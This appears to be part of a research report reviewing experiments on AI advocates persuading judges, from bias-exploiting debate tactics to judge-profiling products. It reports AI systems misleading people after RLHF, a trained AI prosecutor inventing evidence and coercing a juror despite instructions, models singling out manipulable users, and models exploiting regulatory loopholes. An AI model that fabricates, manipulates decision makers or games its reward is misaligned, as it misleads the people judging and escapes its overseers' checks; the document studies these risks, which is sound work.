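Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. The equation predicts that 69.3% of people choose A when A uses a tactic, and 52.0% when B does. Half of that gap is the reported result, a shift of 8.6 points towards the side with the tactic (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

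An effect of this size matters most in close cases. If a deserving side would otherwise win 70% of the time, an opponent's tactic that lowers its log-odds of winning by 0.366 would reduce that to about 62%. The same tactic would reduce a 90% chance to about 86%.

The raw results are less tidy than the equation.

| Who used a tactic | Participants | Chose side A | Equation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
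| Neither side | 72 | 71% | 61% |
| Side A | 148 | 67% | 69% |
| Side B | 149 | 50% | 52% |

Compared with the plain debates, a tactic seems to have helped only the second speaker. Side B's share rose from 29% to 50% when B used one, while side A's share fell from 71% to 67% when A did. The equation treats a tactic as equally effective for either side, so it averages over this difference. The difference may well be due to chance, since only 72 people read a plain debate and the 95% interval for side A's 71% runs from about 59% to 80%. The evidence that the tactics had an effect comes mostly from the gap between side A's share when A used a tactic (67%) and when B did (50%), which is based on many more people.

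Each tactic also had a positive estimate of its own, but none was statistically significant.

| Tactic | Participants | Shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the four tactics differ in effectiveness, so this table doesn't show that length works better than fallacies. With about 75 people per tactic, they could have missed even a fairly large difference. The table also doesn't show that anchoring works at all in this setting.

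### Speaking order and noticing the tactic

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any tactic. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%.

However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The stories also differed in difficulty. Among participants who explained their choice, 72% were right about one story and 29% about another. With only four stories, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from speaking first and how much from accusing the more plausible suspect.

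After giving their verdict, participants answered questions about bias. Most could not reliably tell whether a debater had used a tactic. About 55% of those who read an altered debate reported noticing some bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 people who read an altered debate correctly identified the side with the tactic. Those 88 ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

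That result may not mean that warnings would help, because people answered the questions after giving their verdict. Someone who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. People who correctly identified the side using the tactic were also no better at finding the culprit, with 52% correct against 51%. This makes some sense, because the tactic supported the correct answer half the time, and in those cases distrusting the manipulative argument leads to the wrong answer. Familiarity with the tactic didn't protect people either.

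Participants who based their decision on physical evidence, such as the marks in the carpet, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But most of the participants who relied on physical evidence had read the two easier stories. They also chose the side with the tactic about as often as anyone else. Relying on physical evidence may help people find the truth without making them harder to influence.

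### How far the result extends

Before testing the manipulative arguments on people, Liu and colleagues had six AI models judge each altered debate. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate what an average attempt would achieve. But training an advocate to win would also select for arguments that work, so the filter may make the experiment more realistic in that respect. The researchers told the models which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether such tactics would emerge from training.

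The opponents in these debates also never responded to the tactics, because the researchers rewrote one side to use a tactic and left the other side's words unchanged. Nobody pointed out a false choice between two explanations or asked what a piece of jargon meant. A real opponent could do that, and it might weaken the tactic's effect, since the German car experts were much less influenced by an anchor once they had given reasons against it.

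Finally, only about 51% of participants found the culprit, which is close to guessing, and the figure was much the same in the plain debates. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the person whom earlier readers of the story had most often thought guilty. In these debates, a tactic influenced verdicts more than being right did. This is worrying for close cases, but it doesn't show that a trick can defeat strong evidence. The experiment shows that people judging difficult debates can be influenced, which is somewhat less than the title's claim that biases have "compromised" debate.

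### Debates that helped people judge

Other experiments have found that AI debates make people more accurate. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for an answer unopposed. An AI advocate might be in either situation, since a court normally hears both sides, while an insurance reviewer may read only the claimant's appeal.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half of them in agreement with mainstream science and half sceptical of it. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered once, spent three rounds questioning either two debating copies of GPT-4o or a single copy, and then answered again.

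Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The mainstream group was 15.2 percentage points more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. The sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate with a debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

Some participants heard from a single AI adviser, with no one arguing the other side. In 140 of these sessions, the participant started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and about half had switched by the end. When the participant started with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, about 75% switched. The truth therefore had an advantage even without an opposing adviser, but advisers still succeeded alarmingly often when arguing for a wrong answer. The advisers mostly cited conflicting evidence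 and rarely tried to build rapport or tell stories, so they did not need obvious emotional tactics to mislead people.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people and a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5. They chose technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

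So debate can correct people who start out wrong, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. This result is consistent with the detective-story experiment, because a procedure can improve judgment on average and still reward a debater who manipulates. Carro and colleagues compared people before and after a debate whose debaters had no instructions to exploit biases, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tactics that exploit them.

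*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects to using consultancy as the comparison, arguing that forcing an adviser to defend an assigned answer, which it might not endorse, makes consultancy artificially weak. An adviser free to choose its answer would mislead people less. This is a fair criticism of debate as a method for training AI, but it matters less for advocacy, because an advocate always has an assigned side.

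Carro and colleagues also combined several people's verdicts in a vote that gave more weight to confident verdicts, and accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion did not improve accuracy further. The result is encouraging for grant panels and appeal courts, which already decide in groups, but voting helps mainly when people make different mistakes, and it can strengthen the effect of a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and a tactic gives each person a 58.6% chance of choosing the manipulated side. A majority of three independent voters would choose that side about 63% of the time, and a majority of seven about 68%.

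### Whether personal information adds persuasive power

The AI systems in these debates knew nothing about their human judges in advance. An advocate with a profile of the judge might do better. The study most often cited for this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

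GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the personal facts. Participants who debated it then had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent than participants who debated a person without such facts (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). When GPT-4 with the facts and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. The facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage.

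The personal facts may have made GPT-4 much more persuasive or not helped at all. The original article concluded that they helped, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported an error in the comparison between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, which is no longer statistically significant. The correction does not change the finding that GPT-4 with personal facts outperformed people.

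*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a far larger sample, enough to measure small effects. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's opinion and written reasons for it. In the other two, they trained models on this material together with nine facts about each person, such as age and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an additional 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation moved opinions by about 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for very little of the persuasion.

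Smaller studies have mixed results on whether personalisation makes appeals more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two experiments on appeals for charitable donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one experiment, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This should concern anyone who relies on a judge's profile, since many of its entries will be based on too few rulings to be reliable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly tested personalisation.

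An AI system can also become more likeable without becoming more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing an AI system's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on how much they gave. A judge might similarly find one advocate's filings more agreeable and still rule the same way.

These results suggest that an advocate gains little from knowing a decision maker's age or politics. They are weaker evidence about judge profiles, which draw on past decisions about the same kinds of question. Knowing that a judge reads statutes by their text probably helps a lawyer more than knowing her age. None of the studies gave a model a record of a person's biases and told it to exploit them. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at using information about a person.

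Rahman and colleagues tested debates in which both sides knew the judge's background and beliefs, but only with AI judges that imitated the human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had this information and 77.3% when they didn't. If people responded the same way, giving the information to both sides would do little harm, but giving it to only one side could still be a problem.

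### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found that information persuaded people much more than personalisation did. They gave the models one of eight strategies. The most persuasive, presenting a lot of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Telling a model to appeal to the person's moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

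The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. In openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For the most persuasive combination of methods, the researchers estimated that nearly 30% of claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

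The false claims may not be why the arguments persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model producing many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer could penalise fabrication without making the model much less persuasive, which would help anyone writing a rule for AI advocates.

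It is less clear whether persuading people with many facts exploits a bias. Someone who learns ten relevant things has good reason to change their mind. But a reader who can't check the claims may treat their number as a sign of a strong case, and the length tactic in the detective stories relied on a similar tendency. The experiments with political issues can't separate these two effects, because there was no opponent and no fixed record of evidence. In the warehouse case, the employer's lawyer could check each claim against the medical notes. A busy claims reviewer would be easier to overwhelm with a long, confident appeal if there were no opposing lawyer.

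Persuasiveness also depends on format. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Much advocacy consists of written documents, so results from chats may overstate how persuasive an AI advocate's filings would be. They may be a better guide to negotiation, where the two sides talk to each other.

### Studies with judges and lawyers

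No published experiment appears to have given sitting judges AI-written advocacy and measured how they ruled. The nearest large trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), was run with Pakistan's judiciary and randomly assigned 1,559 judges to different kinds of training, with or without an AI assistant. The assistant helped the judges with their work and did not argue for any party.

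Legal experts have rated AI-written legal text highly. In a study led by Julian Nyarko, 16 American law professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI answers well above those of other professors and flagged them as potentially misleading far less often, according to Stanford University (2026). An advocate needs to be as clear as a tutor, but a tutor isn't trying to win, and the professors had no opposing argument to weigh.

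In *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied advocacy more directly, using AI models as the judges and real appeal cases from several countries, including Ireland. The models were "significantly influenced" by the quality of the arguments, according to The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026). A good judge should also respond to good arguments, so this influence is not a defect in itself, but it becomes one when the better argument comes from the side that could afford a better advocate.

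AI judges are a poor substitute for human judges in this research. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates that made people more accurate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

The missing experiment may not matter much for the $900,000 demand. Guthrie and colleagues found that judges award more after reading about a lawyer's $10 million demand, and there is no obvious reason why the number would have less effect if an AI system had chosen it. Nobody has tested whether AI advocates can find subtler tactics that work on trained judges, or whether a profile of a particular judge makes those tactics stronger. Researchers could test both by giving judges hypothetical cases with AI-written briefs, since they could hardly assign real litigants to face a manipulative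 opponent.

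## Experiments that reward AI systems for winning

In the detective-story experiment, researchers told the AI debaters which tactics to use. A developer training an AI advocate may instead reward it for winning and let it find its own methods. Several research groups have run small versions of this training, mostly with another AI model as the decision maker. Their systems learned to invent evidence, pressure the decision maker and look for gaps in rules. It is much less clear whether they also learned to exploit cognitive biases, partly because few of the researchers checked.

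### Training on human approval

Some of the clearest early evidence came from chatbots. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot earns more reward for answers the second model rates highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could check a model's work before and after this training. Participants had a few minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a working program.

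After the model's training, participants approved more of its answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that participants accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

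Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) followed this with experiments on simulated users, a few of whom gave good ratings to manipulative replies. Even when only 2% of users did so, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while treating the others acceptably. Xuhao Hu and colleagues (2026) found that dishonesty learned in training can also spread to unrelated tasks.

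But training a model to win doesn't always make its audience less accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, and a model judge then answered questions more accurately. They found no benefit when they trained a model to persuade the judge unopposed. An opponent with the same training can presumably expose many of the other side's tricks. If so, one-sided experiments are a better guide to an insurance appeal that only one reviewer reads than to a trial with lawyers on both sides.

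### A prosecutor rewarded for belief in guilt

In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, an AI prosecutor argues before an AI juror and nobody speaks for the defence. The cases come from records of 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as prosecutors on 1,121 of the cases and kept 100 for testing. The juror was a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A "neutral" juror started with a 50% probability of guilt and a "stubborn" one with 10%.

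Training used the outcome-only reward described earlier, which was the rise in the juror's probability of guilt over three arguments plus a small score for correct formatting. Training lasted 100 steps.

Training made the prosecutors far more persuasive. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 0.49, and Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37. After training, both raised it by 0.86. This juror started at 0.1, so its final probability of guilt averaged about 0.96 and could have been below 0.5 in at most about eight of the 100 test cases. The evidence lists include facts that help the defendants, so a juror convinced this often was hardly separating weak cases from strong ones.

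Fabrications also rose, from about one per game to more than six with the stubborn juror. By the end, nearly every game with that juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% of games with the neutral juror. The prosecutor also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per game. Besides fabrication, the strategies that increased most were misrepresenting real evidence and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach).

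In one test case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor had been asked to be honest about what it presented, but it invented a handwritten note, which it treated as a confession, and "a public-house surveillance video". The video could not have existed, because the court's records end in 1913. The prosecutor also claimed that the bag had been in a room only one of the defendants could enter, although the room's key was on the outside of the door, and that the probability of guilt was now over 90%.

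A human juror would have found the video ridiculous. The model juror had less reason to doubt it, because it had been told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was always true. Under that assumption, an invented confession is as convincing as a real one. The sixfold increase is therefore a poor estimate of how much an advocate would fabricate if it trained against people who check its claims. It does show that an advocate trained only on outcomes can learn to exploit something the decision maker fails to check. A claims reviewer who has no time to compare a long appeal letter with the medical notes might be in a similar position.

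After training, both models also fabricated substantially more than before in two tasks they had not been trained on. In one, the model had to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features that the house might or might not have. In the other, it gave nutrition advice from a short list of true and false claims.

### Fabrication without knowing it

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues collected claims the prosecutors had invented and asked the same models whether each one was a fact about the case. They asked once outside the trial, giving the model the evidence list, and once mid-argument, just before the point where the claim had appeared.

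The models accepted more of the false claims when in the prosecutor's role. They also became worse at recognising any given set of fabrications as training went on, even though the fabrications from later in training were easier to identify. Wei and colleagues conclude that the prosecutors sometimes presented claims they could recognise as unsupported, and sometimes failed to recognise that their claims were unsupported.

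This matters for rules that depend on knowledge, such as the duty of candor. If training makes an AI advocate worse at distinguishing facts in the record from claims it made up, a lawyer gets little protection from asking it whether its draft is accurate.

In another version of the training, Wei and colleagues also taught the prosecutors to tell real evidence from invented or altered evidence. The prosecutors became almost perfect at this, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The reward for persuasion had not changed, so they still gained from making false claims, even when they could recognise them as false.

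### Instructions, examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues also tried to steer the prosecutors more directly. They used a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies on their list, permitted 31 and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained some prosecutors on 614 examples in which an auditor model (an AI model that labels the tactics in another model's text) had found no misaligned strategy. The examples came either from the untrained prosecutor or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model.

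Finally, they changed the reward to

r = (μ₃ − μ₀) + 0.1f − 0.3m

where μ₃ − μ₀ is the rise in the juror's probability of guilt, f is the formatting score, and m is the number of the 11 misaligned strategies that the auditor model found in the game.

| Method | When measured | Fall in misaligned strategies, Qwen3-4B | Fall, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
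| Longer prompt, own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Longer prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Longer prompt, penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Longer prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's examples, penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The gains from prompts and examples faded quickly once training rewarded the prosecutors only for the outcome. Their written reasoning showed that they had identified the strategies the prompt forbade, but they used those strategies in their arguments anyway. A developer who tells an advocate not to manipulate the judge, but rewards it only for winning, should expect the reward to override the instruction.

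The penalty worked better because it changed what the training rewarded. It reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones, which include fabrication. This may be partly because the formula counts kinds of misconduct, not instances. Inventing one witness lowers the prosecutor's reward by 0.3, and inventing five more doesn't lower it further. If the inventions together raise the juror's probability by 0.4, the prosecutor still gains 0.1.

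The penalty also limited how persuasive the prosecutors became. With the longer prompt and the penalty, their effect on the juror grew by 26% to 27% over training. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised that growth to 31% for the smaller model and 48.5% for the larger. Outcome-only training from the ordinary prompt had increased the effect by about 75% and 130%, respectively. But part of that larger increase came from the juror believing in things that never happened, and an honest advocate has no reason to want that part.

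Combining the longer prompt, the borrowed examples and the penalty gave the best results overall, roughly matching the balance of persuasion and misconduct in GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the prosecutors on a juror from another company, DeepSeek. However, the same model labelled the strategies and acted as juror in training, so a tactic it was bad at detecting could have both escaped the penalty and swayed the verdict.

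### Biases that the penalty leaves alone

None of this would discourage the warehouse advocate from demanding $900,000, because Wei and colleagues count anchoring as an aligned strategy and do not penalize it. They also accept the "door-in-the-face" technique, which they define as starting with a large request and following it with a smaller, more reasonable one. An inflated opening demand in a settlement negotiation often works this way. They permit priming as well, and their definition of it includes the "often unconscious" activation of thoughts. The longer prompt described all of these strategies to the prosecutors as legitimate.

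The older list that Wei and colleagues adapted had a more suitable category, "Exploiting Weakness", which covered taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities. They replaced it with three narrower categories: belief coercion, impersonating an authority, and misstating the rules of the decision, such as who has the burden of proof. These suit a criminal trial, but they don't cover a judge's susceptibility to large numbers or her distrust of an accent. A very literal auditor might treat any demand for a stated sum as belief coercion, and so penalise a well-supported demand for $200,000 as much as one for $900,000.

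There is some evidence that the omission matters. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and prosecutors. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final probability of guilt. Logical argument and anchoring were also positively associated with it. These are correlations, and because the trials had no damages to set, "anchoring" here means something looser than proposing a number. But if a tactic helps and is not penalised, penalising other tactics gives the advocate more reason to use it. Wei and colleagues report changes over training only for the 11 misaligned strategies, so it is unknown whether anchoring became more common.

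The choice is easy to understand because an auditor can check a fabrication against the evidence list. No similar list shows whether a framing informs or misleads the juror. A developer could quickly move anchoring to the forbidden list, but the auditor would then have to tell an exploitative anchor from an ordinary opening figure.

### Procedural pressure and loopholes

An advocate can also win by making the case too expensive or too slow for the other side. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits in which a plaintiff agent and a defendant agent choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions, changing the venue or offering to settle. The judge is a set of probabilities. A "permissive" judge has a 65% grant rate and a low tendency to impose sanctions, while a "strict" judge has a 35% grant rate and a high tendency to impose them. The agents can see these figures,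 so they have a simple profile of the judge.

Badhe compared four ways of choosing moves. The win rate below counts a settlement as half a win. The Bradley–Terry rating is calculated from the results of matches between every pair of methods, and higher is better.

| Method | Win rate | Bradley–Terry rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 74.2% | −97.6 |
| Learned choice of tactic, with GPT-4o choosing the move | 57.1% | 99.6 |
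| GPT-4o alone | 43.3% | 95.9 |
| Handwritten rules | 25.4% | −97.9 |

The trained agent comes first by win rate but is level with the handwritten rules by rating. Badhe suggests that ratings can favour methods that keep most games close and avoid severe losses. A simpler explanation is that the trained agent practised only against the handwritten rules, for 300 games. When all four methods played each other, it had an advantage only over the handwritten rules. The 74.2% is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning produces a strong litigator.

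The reward also makes it hard to draw conclusions about what winning encourages. During the game it was

r = 0.20 × (rise in the opponent's burden) − 0.01 × (rise in own costs) − 0.01 × (rise in own burden)

with 5 points added at the end if the plaintiff won and 5 subtracted if the defendant won. Twenty-five units of burden on the opponent were therefore worth as much as the bonus for a win. An agent trained on this formula did not have to discover that burdening the other side can help it win, because the reward paid for the burden directly.

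One sequence that Badhe describes alternates document requests with settlement offers, keeping each request small enough to avoid sanctions. Every step is allowed, but together they raise the opponent's costs. Surprisingly, the trained agent scored only about 1 on Badhe's measure of exploitative pressure, far below the untrained methods. GPT-4o alone scored about 11, and the handwritten rules, which won least often, scored about 24.

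The trained agent also showed little sign of adapting to the judge. Its pressure score was 1.01 with the permissive judge and 1.12 with the strict one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A tendency to grant motions is not a cognitive bias, so an agent that adapted to it would be doing what lawyers do when they learn how a judge runs her court.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems for studying loopholes. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then rewarded a model for good outcomes under the old rules, such as saving money on air fares, without asking it to look for loopholes.

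Across these 32 systems, the trained model's plans covered 61.25% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Generating many plans with the model before this training already covered 53.75%, perhaps because its earlier training data described some of these well-documented loopholes. In 20 systems set in fictional worlds, the trained model covered 52.1% of the loopholes, while generating many plans without this training covered 60.6%.

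The results on penalties are more relevant to AI advocates. When Liu and colleagues made the penalties in the rules up to 20 times larger, the model took longer to find its first successful loophole but eventually found about as many, presumably because it could still earn points in ways that the penalties did not cover. A penalty on 11 named persuasion tactics may have the same weakness.

### Advocates that know who is deciding

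An advocate has to use information about a person to exploit that person's bias. Siedler (2026), in *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation*, trained a small model to choose the personalities of a three-member defence team in invented court cases. The model took the case and the prosecution team's personalities as input and proposed traits such as "measured-skeptic" and "calm-analyst" for the defence. Its reward was the judge's confidence in the verdict, positive for an acquittal and negative for a conviction.

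The trained model's teams won 41.1% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the best fixed combination of traits. The gap is small, and the figures aren't directly comparable because Gemini 2.5 Pro played every part in the trials that produced the 37.5%, while DeepSeek-R1 played the advocates in the training trials. Siedler also proposed presenting the same evidence to a "Strict Legalist", a "Compassionate Reformer" and an "Unbiased Machine", but gives no results. That experiment would have directly tested whether the best team depends on who is judging.

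Models seem to adapt to a described judge without special training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 questions that the models answered consistently. They then let each model choose which side to argue before a judge whose described character conflicted with the model's view. In one example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

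The models often switched to the side that the judge would probably favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they expected an opponent, while the models from Anthropic and Google switched more often when they did not.

This does not show that adapting to a judge helps the debater. Carro and colleagues told the judge, itself an AI model, to be objective, and it never took on the character that the debaters had read about. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their original view. An AI advocate also cannot change sides, since its principal has already chosen one. But it can choose which arguments to emphasise, and these results suggest that it might choose them to suit a judge's profile even if nobody had trained it to.

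None of these experiments shows a trained system exploiting a named person's bias. Williams and colleagues came closest, with models that learned to single out the few users who responded well to manipulation. Those users were simulated types with built-in susceptibility. A real judge's profile is far noisier, and an advocate would receive her verdicts much less often than those models received user ratings. Still, the result makes it plausible that an advocate could learn such targeting with accurate information and enough practice.

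### Model judges as stand-ins for people

A developer can run thousands of practice trials overnight with a model as the judge, but not with a human. Most AI advocates trained to win will therefore learn from model judges, and what they learn may not work on people.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, give the most detailed account of how AI judges respond to legal argument. They chose 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models wrote a total of 1,200 arguments for the two sides. The researchers then presented opposing arguments by different models to 20 AI judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of time to reason.

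They measured how far a judge's decisions depended on who wrote the arguments. If two advocates met n times before a judge and won m₁ and m₂ of the cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair was

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so a judge who ignored the arguments should have favoured neither, and p should have been close to 0. An advocate that won 75% of the time would give a p of 0.25. The results imply that, averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

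A judge should be swayed by better arguments, but it is harder to justify being swayed by the order in which they appear. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

Some judges that seemed hard to persuade were inconsistent. GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, was among the least persuadable when it read both sides, but it changed its verdict in 58% of trials when the order of the two sides changed. When it read only an argument against the verdict it had reached on its own, it switched 82% of the time. An advocate trained with such a judge would learn mostly from noise.

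Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and to pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, little more than the 90 or so expected if both had guessed. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest overall, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently rated GPT-4o's arguments the least persuasive, and neither graduate ranked them last. Two graduates who agreed so little beyond chance are a weak standard, and neither was a judge. Still, the comparison suggests that model judges respond to some features of an argument that matter less to people with legal training.

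Model judges also differ from each other. In all four Qwen set-ups, the advocate who made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of the time. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, that advocate won only 43% to 45% of the time. An advocate trained with a Qwen judge could learn to make many arguments, and then do worse before Gemini or a human judge who dislikes long briefs. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment was also a Qwen model, though a newer one, so some of what the prosecutors learned may work only on Qwen models.

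Other evidence suggests that some tactics carry over from models to people. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward could come from a model that predicted human preferences, and the trained system then misled human participants. The manipulative debates in the detective-story experiment, which had all passed a test on AI judges, also swayed people. Neither study compared the same tactic's effect on models and on people, so it is unclear how much of the effect carries over.

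How well a tactic learned against a model judge works on people probably depends on why it works. A fabricated confession works on anyone who believes it and cannot check it. An anchor should work on people, as the experiments with judges show, but an advocate will learn to use it in training only if the model judge is also susceptible. A tactic that exploits a quirk of the model judge, such as a tendency to favor more arguments, may not work on people at all. Researchers have begun to build models that imitate named justices, and an advocate trained against an accurate imitation could learn to exploit any biases the imitation shared with the justice.

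## Judge-profiling products and the laws against them

Companies have sold judge analytics, the statistical or AI analysis of how a named judge decides, to American law firms for more than a decade, so an AI advocate doesn't have to work out a judge's habits for itself. France made much of this analysis a crime in 2019. French legislators worried mainly about pressure on judges and about litigants choosing their judge, and much less about advocates exploiting a judge's biases.

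### From grant rates to descriptions of reasoning

The older products mostly compile statistics about judges. Lex Machina, which began as a Stanford University project on patent lawsuits and now belongs to LexisNexis, collects court records, labels motions by type and outcome, and groups the results by judge. A lawyer can look up how often a judge ends cases before trial or how long that judge's cases usually last.

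Grant rates are often based on small samples, and they also depend on what lawyers choose to file. Suppose one judge readily excludes expert witnesses and another rarely does. If lawyers know this, they will bring weak motions only before the first judge, and both judges may end up with the same grant rate of one half.

Newer products use language models to describe how a judge reasons. One comes from Bench IQ, a start-up co-founded by Jimoh Ovbiagele, who earlier co-founded the legal research company ROSS Intelligence. Its sales argument is that judges write full opinions for only a small share of their rulings, so ordinary legal research misses most of what they do. This is a fair criticism of older tools, but a product that covers more rulings may still explain them incorrectly. When a judge denies a motion in one line, her reasons may not be in the record at all, and a language model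 can still produce a plausible account of them. A good test would have the product predict rulings it has not seen, with and without the judge's name.

Accuracy claims also need a baseline. Another company, Pre/Dicta, has advertised that it predicts rulings on motions to dismiss with about 85% accuracy, using facts about the judge, the parties and the lawyers instead of the legal arguments. If judges denied 70% of the motions in a test, a program that always predicted "denied" would score 70%, so 85% would be much less impressive than it sounds. In an academic test published in 2017, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman correctly predicted 71.9% of US Supreme Court justices' individual votes over nearly two centuries. Over the most recent century, their model beat a simple baseline by only about five percentage points.

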